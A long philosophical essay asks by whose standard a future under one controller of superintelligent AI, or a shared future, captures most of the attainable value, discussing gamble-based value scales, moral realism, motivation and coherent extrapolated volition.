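# By whose standard a future captures most of the attainable value

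## What it means for a future to capture most of the attainable value

Writers who think about the very long run often compare how good the future will be with how good it could have been. Advanced AI has made this comparison more pressing because it could concentrate power. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI, lists ways this could happen, including a small group using AI to seize a state, machines that replace human labour shifting most wealth to the owners of capital, and one country coming to dominate the rest. At the extreme, a single controller, meaning one person or a group acting as one, would decide how nearly all resources are used from then on. In a shared future, many people with different values would each decide how to use part of the resources.

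A common claim is that a future under a single controller would capture only a small part of the attainable value. The reasoning in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct moral view, and so the less likely that bargaining among them will lead to a very good future. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that someone who commands an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI far more capable than any human) and has no rivals left to fear would behave better and in time become a better person, probably leading to "good or even near-optimal outcomes", with a 1–10% risk of very bad ones.

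These may not be a low and a high forecast of the same quantity. "Correct" and "near-optimal" both depend on a standard that neither word specifies. A standard is the set of values by which someone, the evaluator, scores a future as better or worse. The evaluator may or may not live in that future. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* proposes making the future great "on its own terms". In a discussion of that proposal, one participant used the present to illustrate why a standard needs an evaluator. The present is certainly good on that participant's terms, compared with ancient Rome, but the present itself isn't the type of thing that can care.

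Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a small model to compare a future controlled by one person with a future controlled by many. It sorts powerful people into three types. Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse societies of flourishing beings. Rivals want equally vast resources for incompatible purposes. Easygoers want something like a happy, human Milky Way and care little about what happens further out. In an auction of space, easygoers get the nearby galaxies, while bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant ones. The future's score is the bodhisattvas' share of the distant galaxies. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A single controller chosen at random then yields an expected score of about 0.0001, because there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the controller is a bodhisattva. A million powerholders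 chosen at random yield about one half.

Suppose the people and the auction stay the same, but an easygoer does the scoring. Almost every random controller is an easygoer too. If easygoers want roughly the same Milky Way, the expected score is close to 1 whether there is one powerholder or a million. The loss from concentrated power almost disappears, although every galaxy ends up in the same hands as before. Forethought is open that the "correct" moral system in the model is the one its author would endorse on reflection, and that the author assumes this system treats twice the resources as worth twice as much.

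### A scale built from gambles

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) scores futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, which need not be the best that physics allows. A near-best future, or "eutopia", scores above 0.9. A mostly-great future scores above 0.5, which is what capturing most of the attainable value means in the technical sense.

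The numbers can't come from weighing civilizations, so the authors take them from comparisons between gambles. Pick a future F that is better than extinction. On one side, put F for certain. On the other, put a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. When p is nearly 1 the gamble is better (unless F is itself about as good as the best), and when p is nearly 0, F is better. Somewhere in between the two are equally good, and F's score is the value of p at that point:

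v(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

So a future scores below 0.5 exactly when an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is better than having that future for certain. Futures worse than extinction score below 0. For example, if an even gamble between the best feasible future and some horrible future is exactly as good as extinction, the horrible future scores −1.

Anyone who gives a single controller's future a score of 0.1 is therefore saying that it is just as good as a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future, with extinction the other nine times. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this can sound strange. If most futures score low, people should hope for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction over a guarantee of many futures that would be wonderful in absolute terms. Someone can hope for the gamble because it has the better prospects and still think it very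 wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf. The line at 0.5 has no special significance, since going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds exactly as much value as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

### Which moral views the scale can represent

The method works only for a view whose ranking of prospects (possible outcomes with probabilities attached) meets four conditions. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) takes these conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Each condition rules out moral views that people hold or might hold.

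Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. A view violates it by treating some pairs as incomparable, such as a future of contemplative orders and one of restless explorers. MacAskill calls completeness a very substantive assumption, though he notes that some views with gaps in their ranking still allow a form of measurement. A view that rejects the idea of impartial goodness has no ranking.

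Transitivity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A view that compares two futures only by the welfare of the people who exist in both can violate this. For example, Ann has a welfare of 2 and Ben 1 in the first of three futures, Ben has 2 and Cal 1 in the second, and Cal has 2 and Ann 1 in the third. On this view, the second future is better than the first because Ben is better off, the third is better than the second because Cal is, and the first is better than the third because Ann is. This ranking is circular, so no set of scores can represent it.

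Continuity guarantees that the balancing probability p exists. A view that ranks avoiding extinction above every other consideration violates continuity, because on that view even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction makes the gamble worse than the certainty of any decent future. Independence requires that the ranking of two prospects stay the same when each is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third prospect. Some views about fairness violate independence. If two equally good futures differ only in which of two peoples prospers, someone who values fair chances may think a coin toss between them is better than the certainty of either one.

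For people with such views, "this future captures 5% of the value" has no definite meaning on the 0-to-1 scale, at least not without some modification. However, the scale can accommodate many non-consequentialists, who deny that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. They can rank every outcome and still forbid some ways of bringing about the best one.

### Where the standard enters the percentage

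A percentage on this scale depends on the standard through the ranking, through the zero and through the maximum.

How a future ranks depends on the standard used to judge it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss without autonomy or growth. This might be close to the best feasible future if conscious experience is all that matters, but it has lost nearly all the attainable value if knowledge, friendship and achievement matter in themselves.

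The zero also depends on who is judging, though this is easier to overlook. Extinction scores 0, and it requires the absence of a "morally valuable successor", which evaluators can disagree about. Suppose AI systems replace humanity and build a civilization. An evaluator who counts the AI systems' lives will give that future a positive score, possibly a high one, while an evaluator who sees value only in human life will consider it extinction and give it 0.

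Even with the ranking fixed, where the zero is set can change whether a future counts as capturing most of the attainable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, free and wonderfully happy, on a restored Earth or beyond it, with minimal suffering among animals and artificial beings. In one of their illustrations, this future is worth 0.0001 on a view that puts no limit on value, with the best feasible future at 1 and the worst at −1. If the zero is moved down to the worst feasible future and the best stays at 1, the common-sense utopia scores (0.0001 + 1) / 2, or 0.50005. The view still ranks gambles the same way, but the share of attainable value this future captures has risen from a hundredth of one percent to just over half.

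The maximum also depends on the standard, because each moral view has its own best feasible future. A hedonist and someone who wants the cosmos left as a nature preserve would give a score of 1 to different futures, and each may consider the other's close to worthless. The choice of percentile matters too. In a toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The 99.9th percentile of that product is about 0.48, and the 99.99th works out at about 0.64. A future with a product of 0.3 is mostly great against the lower benchmark but not against the higher one.

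Writers measure the value of a future against different standards, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Some use the best feasible future. *The value of moral diversity* uses "total available value", which a future reaches when all the contested resources go to the correct values. Others use "potential value" without specifying a percentile, or what humans in general would achieve. For example, Forethought puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5–10% of what it might be. If the upper figure is right, and a single controller's future would be worth 5% of the best feasible future, one writer could report that it captures 5% of the best feasible future and another that it captures half of what humanity would achieve on average, without disagreeing about how good it is.

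### Linear and satiable views

Much of the disagreement about scores is over how value grows with resources. On a linear view, doubling the resources doubles the value, if they are used equally well. Total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, is the standard example. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that Earth-originating civilization could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

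A satiable view can be almost fully satisfied with a small share of the resources. The easygoers in the auction model, for example, want little more once they have one good galaxy. Philosophers discussed related views well before the current debate. Beckstead (2013) argued against views on which additional lives have diminishing marginal value, treating them as one of the strongest objections to the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future.

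Moorhouse and MacAskill use a second pair of terms, "fussy" and "easygoing", to describe how likely a mostly-great future is by a given view's standard. They suppose that humanity survives and that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcomes, whatever those may be. A view is fussy if the chance of a future it counts as mostly great is then less than about 1%. The more likely such a future is, the more easygoing the view.

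Total utilitarianism is fussy because capturing most of the attainable value requires using most of the accessible universe and putting those resources to nearly the best use. The paper argues that the value different uses produce per unit of resources is likely to be "fat-tailed", meaning that a few uses do vastly better than the rest. A universe full of free and happy people could therefore still miss most of the attainable value. Part of the evidence is a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the runner-up, but this is weak support for a claim about how best to use whole galaxies. The better argument is that matter can be arranged in an astronomical number of ways, and it would be surprising if most of them were at least half as valuable as the best.

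One easygoing view is "easygoing liberalism", on which material abundance and individual freedom are basically enough. On this view, the common-sense utopia is at least mostly great.

A satiable view is not necessarily easygoing, however. Suppose a view adds up goods and bads separately and caps each total, and that a common-sense utopia around a single star gets halfway to the cap on goods, while a star system's worth of bads gets halfway to the cap on bads. If civilization fills every reachable star and one part in 10²² of its resources goes to bads such as suffering, those bads amount to about one star system's worth. The future then scores about 0.5 or below, however good the rest of it is. To score well on this view, a future must be almost entirely free of bads.

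Capping the value of the whole universe doesn't make the standard easygoing either. If the universe is vast and contains many other civilizations, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total, and over so small a range the value curve is almost a straight line. The remaining view, which probably is easygoing, caps the value of the difference humanity makes at a fairly low level and subtracts bads from goods before applying the cap. But this view is oddly sensitive near the point where goods and bads balance. If a future contains a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to offset them, adding a single common-sense utopia takes it from equal in value to extinction to mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that hard to accept and conclude that most plausible views are fussy. An evaluator who does accept it can keep an easygoing standard and worry much less about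 who controls the distant galaxies.

If a single controller leaves one galaxy to a free and happy society and uses the other 20 billion for harmless monuments, the future scores close to 1 on that easygoing standard and close to 0 on a linear standard that gives no value to monuments.

### Three candidates for the standard

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone prefers. If it is right, moral truth can serve as the standard, and a future's score depends on how much real value it contains, even if everyone living in it is mistaken about what is valuable. A future under a single controller might score very well or very badly. Forethought points out that even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future if people in reasonably good conditions tend to discover the moral truth and act on it. It adds that a surprising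 number of readers of early drafts believed this.

Another candidate standard is everyone's idealized values combined. A person's idealized values are what they would value after learning the relevant facts and reflecting in conditions they endorse. An aggregation rule then combines many people's scores into one. One example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to act on what humans would want in common if they knew more and thought longer. Another is the ideal in John (2025) that AI should answer to a process sensitive to "every person's entire value function". John compares this to enlightened preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. By this kind of standard, a controller's future scores well to the extent that it gives other people what they would want on reflection, whether or not they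 had any say in it.

The remaining candidate is the evaluator's own values, usually in idealized form. This standard suits subjectivism, the view that what is valuable depends on someone's attitudes. MacAskill suggests that readers who doubt moral realism can replace talk of the correct moral view with "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". The percentage then depends on who is evaluating, so two evaluators can give the same future 0.9 and 0.001 without either being wrong. The controller will probably give a high score to the future he or she has arranged.

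An evaluator has to score both futures by the same standard, whichever standard they choose. Suppose an evaluator with linear values scores a stranger's rule near 0 because the stranger would use the galaxies for something the evaluator considers worthless. If eight billion people, including the evaluator, instead divide the galaxies equally, and each wants something the others consider worthless, the evaluator's values govern one eight-billionth of the total before any trade, so this future also scores near 0. The low score for the stranger's rule is accurate, but it gives no reason to prefer the shared future. It would also be unfair to mark the stranger's rule down for missing the moral truth and then praise the shared future because its inhabitants got what they wanted.

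## Judging by moral truth

When moral truth is the standard, how good a future is depends on which moral view is correct. People's preferences may still matter, if satisfying them is valuable on that view, but universal approval can't make a future good by itself. Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, contrasts realists with antirealists, who think nothing outside the whole set of our moral judgments could make those judgments true or false.

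### A realism built from human interests

A realist can start from ordinary facts about what is good for someone, as Railton (1986) does in *Moral Realism*, without believing in moral laws written into the universe. In Railton's example, Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. To find out what is good for him, Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, character and circumstances, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, which is clear fluids. Facts about Lonnie's constitution and condition make the fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus merely recognizes this.

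Railton then moves from one person's point of view to everyone's. He holds that conduct is morally right to the extent that a fully informed judge, who gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected, would rationally approve of it. He is mainly concerned with right and wrong, though he thinks the argument may extend to moral value. Applied to whole futures, this standard would score them by how well they serve the interests of everyone they affect. This comes close to combining everyone's idealized views, except that for Railton the matter is settled by the facts about what serves people rather than by anyone's opinion, however well informed.

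He thinks we know a fair amount about morality, but that current moralities are wrong in some ways and "could be wrong in quite general ways".

### How a whole society can be mistaken

The best reason to use moral truth as the standard is that a whole society could be wrong about what is just. Every member might believe the society is just even though it discounts the interests of one group. On Railton's account, the injustice can cause alienation, low morale and declining respect for authority before anyone recognizes it, and so may help explain why people eventually change their minds. But he doesn't think people always come to recognize injustice. Plantation slavery in the New World began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

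Suppose that a slave society had conquered the world and persuaded everyone, slaves included, that slavery was right. This future would be a success by a standard based on people's actual approval. A realist can say that it went badly wrong without anyone noticing. Someone who prefers to judge by idealized values might reply that slaveholders and slaves would both have rejected slavery if they had known more and thought longer. They probably would have, but that verdict depends on a prediction about their psychology, while the realist holds that slavery is wrong even if the prediction is false.

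The prediction looks least reliable for beings whose attitudes someone else has designed. Forethought imagines digital minds that never complain, willingly do their work and even enjoy forms of servitude that might be bad. These minds may have no hidden grievance for reflection to uncover. Some realists will still condemn that future, but others may not, because on a theory like Railton's the minds' actual interests matter, and their designers may have shaped those too.

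If there is a moral truth, the charge of "lost value" also means the same thing whoever makes it. If two evaluators give a controller's future very different scores, at least one of them is mistaken. The controller could also be mistaken, and could in principle find that out. If evaluators only report how well the future fits their own values, the controller has no reason to treat any score as a discovery about what he has done.

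Hewitt also argues, on psychological grounds, that believing in moral realism works against people's self-interested bias, because they think a standard outside themselves determines whether their judgments are correct. If so, the belief would be useful in a ruler, though presumably less so in one who was sure he already knew the truth.

Many antirealists would deny that the realist has any advantage here. R. M. Hare, whom Hewitt discusses, thought the two camps were "saying the same thing in different words". Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard tried to recover ordinary talk of moral truth and error from attitudes and plans. If that project succeeds, an antirealist can also sincerely call the unanimous slave society wrong. The realist's remaining advantage is that she can point to something other than anyone's attitudes, including her own, that makes the society wrong.

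### What a single controller would have to get right

By this standard, a single controller's future is mostly great if he finds the moral truth, is moved by it and is able to act on it. It could also be mostly great by luck, but if the target is narrow, luck won't add much. Roughly, then:

P(mostly great) ≈ P(finds it) × P(moved, if he finds it) × P(able, if both)

As an illustration, chances of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 multiply to 0.224, so fairly good odds at each step can leave poor odds overall.

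Forethought asks whether most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of the good and be motivated to pursue it. If a single person is in control, only that person has to change in this way, which is why *Convergence and Compromise* says that even a global dictatorship could have a good chance. Forethought thinks such a change is unlikely to be widespread, even in reasonably good conditions.

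A controller with superintelligent advisers might still fail to find the moral truth. Forethought expects that each person will be able to run billions of simulated processes of reflection, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years, but the controller chooses the advisers and the questions. Politicians today tend to pick advisers who share their outlook, and to ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. A controller might likewise allow only reflection that preserves his religion, or his belief that biological humans matter most. Even an adviser with complete freedom could struggle to explain the truth to him, a task Forethought compares to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

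Railton gives a further reason to worry about power. He argues that societies learn about morality partly because people whose interests they neglect resist, withdraw cooperation or find allies. He expects this learning to be slow where some people can harm others far more easily than those others can harm them, and his examples include slavery and authoritarian government. A controller with no rivals would be close to the most extreme case. Having nobody to fear may make him kinder, as *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues, but it also removes a source of moral information. Superintelligence might replace that source. If moral facts are facts about people's interests, an AI could investigate them directly and report what it found, though the controller would still have to ask.

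A single controller who wants to act on the moral truth could still fail to. Humanity might go extinct first. Early decisions, perhaps including some he made while securing his position, might have ruled out the best futures before he understood what they were. Forethought also worries about false ideas so contagious that considering them is nearly enough to make someone believe them. With a single controller, only one person has to be convinced. On the other hand, a society can fail to get what nearly everyone wants because competition, rather than anyone's choice, determines the outcome. A single controller largely avoids that problem if he really does control what happens.

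### Why knowing the truth may not be enough

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely judge that an act is right and feel no motivation to do it. *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) defines internalists about moral judgment as those who think there is an interesting conceptual connection between making such a judgment and being motivated. Externalists think any interesting connection is contingent, so it may hold for some people and not for others.

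Strandberg sets out three claims that can't all be true: moral judgments express beliefs about objective facts, rational people who make moral judgments are necessarily motivated to act on them, and beliefs can't motivate anyone without a separate desire. A realist has to keep the first claim and so must give up one of the other two, though both are plausible. Realists who are internalists accept the second claim and must reject the third, while those who keep the third must reject the second and become externalists.

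Forethought argues that a controller could fail whether internalism or externalism is true. If internalism is true, people may prefer not to learn moral facts that would move them to act against their own interests, which is perhaps why people dislike lectures about their obligation to give to charity. If externalism is true, people can learn the facts without changing what they do. This may explain why many people who accept that they should give to charity still don't.

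Railton, an externalist, uses David Hume's "sensible knave" as an example of someone who knows what is just and doesn't care. The knave breaks promises and steals whenever it suits him. He can tell just institutions from ones that only look just, and he uses the distinction in his schemes. He agrees that his own attitude is unjust, but he can ask why that should matter to him without misunderstanding the word "unjust". A ruler like him could commission a flawless account of moral truth, accept all of it and still build monuments.

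The internalist half of the argument needs more support. To avoid a truth because it would move him, the controller must already suspect what it is, or at least that acting on it would mean giving up something he wants. Many internalists also claim less than the argument might suggest. Lillehammer attributes to Michael Smith, whose *The Moral Problem* (1994) defends internalism, the principle that someone who judges an act right is motivated to do it unless he is practically irrational, for example through weakness of will. But someone can be motivated to do one thing and still want another more. So even if internalism is true, a controller could learn the truth, be motivated to act on it and still choose the monuments.

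So the argument shows that knowing what is right doesn't guarantee acting on it, but not how often people would fail to act. Examples from charity may be a poor guide to that, because giving to charity leaves the giver with less to spend on himself. A controller could keep a galaxy and still have about 20 billion others to use as morality requires. If one galaxy nearly satisfies his selfish desires, even a weak concern for the good could decide what happens to the rest.

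Forethought accepts much of this reasoning but points out that selfish desires may never run out. Someone could want ever more shrines to his own image or blissful copies of himself, or could collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. The essay also uses billionaires' giving as evidence that wealth doesn't reliably make people generous. It estimates that they hold around $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They donate about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that return. Forethought treats this as weak evidence, which seems right, because today's billionaires still compete with one another for companies and status, and someone who controlled everything would have no need to.

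### Wanting what is best, whatever it is

Two kinds of motivation to do good are easy to confuse. Imagine two controllers who both preserve wild nature on every planet they can reach. One loves wild nature and would preserve it even if he learned that the suffering of wild animals made this a terrible use of planets. The other preserves it because he believes doing so is best, and would stop if he learned otherwise. If preserving nature really is best, the nature lover wants the good *de re*, meaning that he wants the thing that is in fact good. The other controller wants the good *de dicto*, meaning that he wants whatever is good because it is good.

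If preserving nature is best, the nature lover's future and the other controller's are equally valuable. If it isn't, the nature lover's future could lose most of its value, while the other controller's can still recover. A controller's first opinions about how to use whole galaxies are unlikely to be exactly right, so it matters a great deal whether he wants the good de dicto, meaning whatever turns out to be good. Forethought suspects, without survey evidence, that most people don't. It thinks they would find the idea of reflecting on the good senseless, expect their present views to survive it, or see the person they would become as undesirably alien.

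Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after years of earnest moral reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over anyone else. Forethought asks whether you would do what your reflective self recommends. Many people wouldn't, and it isn't obvious that this makes them worse people.

Smith goes further and argues that de dicto concern can be a moral defect. In an example Lillehammer reports, a man can save either his wife or a stranger. He believes that saving his wife is right, and he wants to save her only because he wants to do what is right. Smith calls this a fetish, because the man's wife has become incidental to his motive. On Smith's view, a good person cares directly about what makes acts right. Smith uses the charge against externalists. If a good and strong-willed person who has always been a libertarian becomes convinced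 that voting for the social democrats is right, his motivation will change along with his judgment. Smith argues that an externalist can explain this reliable change only by attributing to him a standing desire to do whatever is right.

Lillehammer replies that good people sometimes need the desire to do what is right. A woman who is temporarily indifferent to her husband's feelings is tempted to have an affair, and that desire stops her. A father learns that his son is a murderer and will be executed if he tells the police. If he tells them because it is right, it seems perverse to demand that he also have wanted, directly, to send his son to his death. Lillehammer's most relevant case is someone who has always thought morality undemanding and then concludes that it requires him to sacrifice everything he has. We can't expect his affections to change at once. A controller who learns that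 he ought to give up most of his plans is in much the same position.

The dispute continues. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco 2025) challenges the fetishism charge again. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now thinks his 1994 book gave the wrong answer on whether reason can criticize what people want for its own sake, and proposes a different one. The charge matters less for scoring futures than for moral psychology. A controller with de dicto concern may leave a far better universe than a warm-hearted one who loves the wrong things, even if that concern would make someone a slightly cold husband.

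### Why the truth might not be so alien

Much of Forethought's pessimism about motivation rests on what it expects moral truth to be like. Forethought argues that, if realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as "very weird and even alien", and that what morality requires is likely to differ from what people wanted to do anyway. The more alien the view, the less likely a controller is to accept or follow it. But if moral truth doesn't depend on our attitudes, it follows only that nothing guarantees it will appeal to us, which isn't evidence that it won't.

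*Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021) argues against the extreme version of the worry, raised by Joe Carlsmith, who asked whether it could turn out that we should maximize helium. The post answers that basic moral truths couldn't have been different, and that anyone who isn't a moral sceptic can already know that pain is bad and that helium isn't the ultimate good. People matter and helium doesn't, even if someone would want nothing but helium after ideal reflection. A realist can therefore still say that a controller who wanted only helium had wasted the universe.

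This reply is persuasive about helium but in some tension with the best argument for realism. Whole societies have been confident and wrong, so our confidence that our own view is roughly right can't count for much. The reply and the argument can be compatible if some moral beliefs are far more secure than others. "Pain is bad" is a good candidate for a secure belief, since it has a much better record than "our way of organizing society is just".

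Two developed versions of realism also make morality look familiar, at least in principle. Railton suggests that moral values may be "objective without being cosmic", because they depend on what matters to people and how their ways of living affect it. Hewitt argues that goodness is a felt quality shared by all pleasant experiences, and badness a felt quality shared by all unpleasant ones. If she is right, everyone who has enjoyed or suffered anything is already acquainted with the facts that morality is about. Her theory leads to hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest total balance of good experience over bad. She argues that its requirements are much closer to common moral intuitions than people often think.

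Hewitt's defence, however, relies on general facts about the situations people actually face, and a controller with billions of galaxies doesn't face those situations. He could turn almost everything he controls into whatever produces the most pleasure, and the result might be nothing like a human society. Forethought suggests that a life optimized for pleasure could come to resemble "some kind of undifferentiated state of bliss", with few meaningful preferences left. So a familiar principle can make very strange demands once someone has the power to follow it fully, which seems to be the most defensible form of Forethought's claim. The controller might readily agree that suffering is bad and pleasure is good, but refuse to act on those principles once he sees what they require.

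A smaller error could also lose most of the attainable value if a few uses of resources are vastly better than all the others, although such an error would rarely matter much in everyday life. *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* acknowledges that someone might start from reasonable beliefs, reflect ideally and still end up with a subtly mistaken view. For example, prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, could be correct even though some sensible people would never come to accept it.

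### Judging a controller without knowing the truth

An evaluator who uses this standard may seem unable to say that a controller will miss the correct moral view if she doesn't know which view that is.

Sometimes she knows enough to judge a future. If pain is bad and helium is worthless, a universe full of either has missed most of the attainable value. In other cases she can still give a probability, just as someone who doesn't know the winning lottery number can say that a given ticket will probably lose. Suppose she sees 50 moral views that disagree about how to use distant galaxies, and she assumes that one is correct and that each is equally likely to be. If the controller got his view from his upbringing and will never question it, the chance that it is correct is 1 in 50, or 2%. If instead there is a 50% chance that his advisers will lead him to the truth, and his odds are otherwise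 unchanged, the chance that he ends up with the correct view is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 51%. To capture most of the value, he must also be motivated by that view and able to act on it.

In this example, the result depends far more on how likely inquiry is to reach the truth than on how many views there are. Two evaluators who are both realists could therefore disagree sharply about the same controller simply because they disagree about moral inquiry. The number 50 is also somewhat arbitrary, since she could count two similar views as one or split one view into many. (How to combine the scores that rival views give the same future is a further problem.)

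Estimates like these, including the 5–10% estimate for the expected value of the future, can change a lot in response to argument. MacAskill's figure was once below 1%. Forethought reports that some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* brought it closer to 10%, before further analysis lowered it slightly. He still thinks it right to be highly uncertain about which view of value is correct. An evaluator with that uncertainty can reasonably report a number, but she should expect it to change as she encounters good new arguments.

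If a controller who never questioned his upbringing has a 2% chance of being right, so does the person evaluating his rule, unless she has inquired in some way that he hasn't. So even if his rule scores low by the standard of moral truth, that is no argument for giving her control of the galaxies instead.

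## Judging by everyone's idealized views combined

An evaluator who doubts her own grasp of moral truth could ask what everyone would want on reflection, with their views combined, instead of relying on any one person's opinion, including her own. People's present approval isn't enough, because a conqueror might have persuaded even slaves to approve of slavery.

### How coherent extrapolated volition works

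The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as a goal for a superintelligent AI rather than a way of scoring futures, but it needs most of the same steps.

The input is every living human mind, which meant about six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote. The AI models each of them in enough detail to predict how their wishes would change. To explain the aim, Yudkowsky describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

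Yudkowsky idealizes people in four ways. They know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They think faster, which also covers thinking better. They are more the people they wish they were, so Fred's wish to kill Steve out of hatred doesn't count if Fred hopes to outgrow hatred and would later be horrified by the wish. They have also "grown up farther together", because someone who reflected alone would miss what people learn from each other. The AI leaves out any desire that a person wouldn't want it to take into account.

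The AI then gives less weight to predictions it has reason to distrust. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle". An example of muddle is someone who would complain whether or not they got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the idealized wish to the person as they are now.

The AI combines the results by looking for strong, clear wishes that many people share and few oppose. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing about something specific. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everyone's life with them.

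Where people still disagree, the AI leaves the matter open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, illustrates this with paperclips and pizza. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI prevents that, but people would go on disagreeing about pizza toppings, so it doesn't interfere with those. In a remark quoted on LessWrong's page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky says that "coherent" is an instruction to act only on the parts of people's wishes that agree, not a prediction that their wishes will agree. If no parts agree, the AI should shut down safely.

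This procedure is only a starting point, because humanity's combined wish could be to replace it. Yudkowsky doubted, even before he finished the essay, that the rules about agreement belonged in the first version. If people have to compromise on everything, they may never agree to get rid of a bad rule.

Leaving disagreements open may be wise for an AI, but it makes an evaluator's job harder. If people still disagree after reflection about how distant galaxies should be used, CEV doesn't rank the futures that differ mainly in that use, and these are the futures the evaluator most wants to compare. To give each of them a percentage, she needs an aggregation rule that also covers cases where people disagree.

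### Three reasons to care what everyone would want

Someone might think that value consists in the combined view, so that a good future is one that people, taken together, would want on reflection. This is subjectivism with humanity in place of the individual. Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view. As Arbital describes his theory, a person who asks what is right is asking what an idealized version of that person would want. Yudkowsky writes that a CEV "has no moral authority", and that he would refuse to help with some things even if everyone coherently wanted them.

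A moral realist might instead treat the combined view as evidence of what is right, usually by appealing to the Condorcet jury theorem. If people choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each person independently has a 60% chance of choosing correctly, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority in the larger group is right about 2% of the time. The theorem also requires errors to be independent, and people who have "grown up farther together", perhaps with the same AI advisers, may all make the same mistake. Schamberger, in *metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, considers what the correct answer could be if moral realism is true, and what it could be if convention or the majority determines it. If the majority's opinion makes an answer correct,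 the vote can't be independent evidence that it is correct.

The remaining reason is fairness. People disagree, someone has to decide what a powerful AI will do, and giving everyone's idealized wishes a say may be the least objectionable way to decide. This is closest to Yudkowsky's reason, since he describes CEV as his attempt "not to be a jerk".

The three reasons lead to different verdicts when the combined view seems mistaken. In one of Arbital's examples, even after any reasonable idealization, 90% of humanity would choose a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. If value consists in what the combined view favors, that world is good and the horrified 10% are wrong. If the combined view is evidence of what is valuable, the world may be terrible, and an evaluator with strong independent evidence that hurting those people is wrong should give it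 a low score. If the reason is fairness, the score measures only how well the world fits a fairly reached decision. The 10% can accept that the procedure was fair to everyone who took part and still think the result is an atrocity.

Someone who appeals to fairness, then, is complaining that the controller ignored what other people would have wanted. "This future captures 5% of the attainable value" is a slightly misleading way to express that complaint.

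### Why a programmer might include everyone

In his main argument for using all of humanity as the input, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build a superintelligence. They are skilled and cautious, and they fear ruining the future through errors they haven't noticed. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in their position. "Study the Qur'an" is useless advice, because he wouldn't take it. They need advice that he could accept and that might still rescue him from his deepest mistakes. Their best option is to tell him to idealize his views and include the whole world's, since he would never agree to include only those of Muslims. Yudkowsky then asks what advice he would give the programmers, and follows it himself.

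The argument excludes any advice that depends on who is giving it. Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, can't recommend "give the world to Dennis" as a general policy, because nobody else has a reason to adopt it.

An obvious objection is that real programmers know who they are. A programmer can consistently prefer that al-Qaeda include all of humanity rather than only its own clerics, and that she herself include only people she trusts rather than all of humanity. She judges one small group to be worse than humanity and another to be better, and she may be right about both. Her following Yudkowsky's advice also won't make al-Qaeda follow it.

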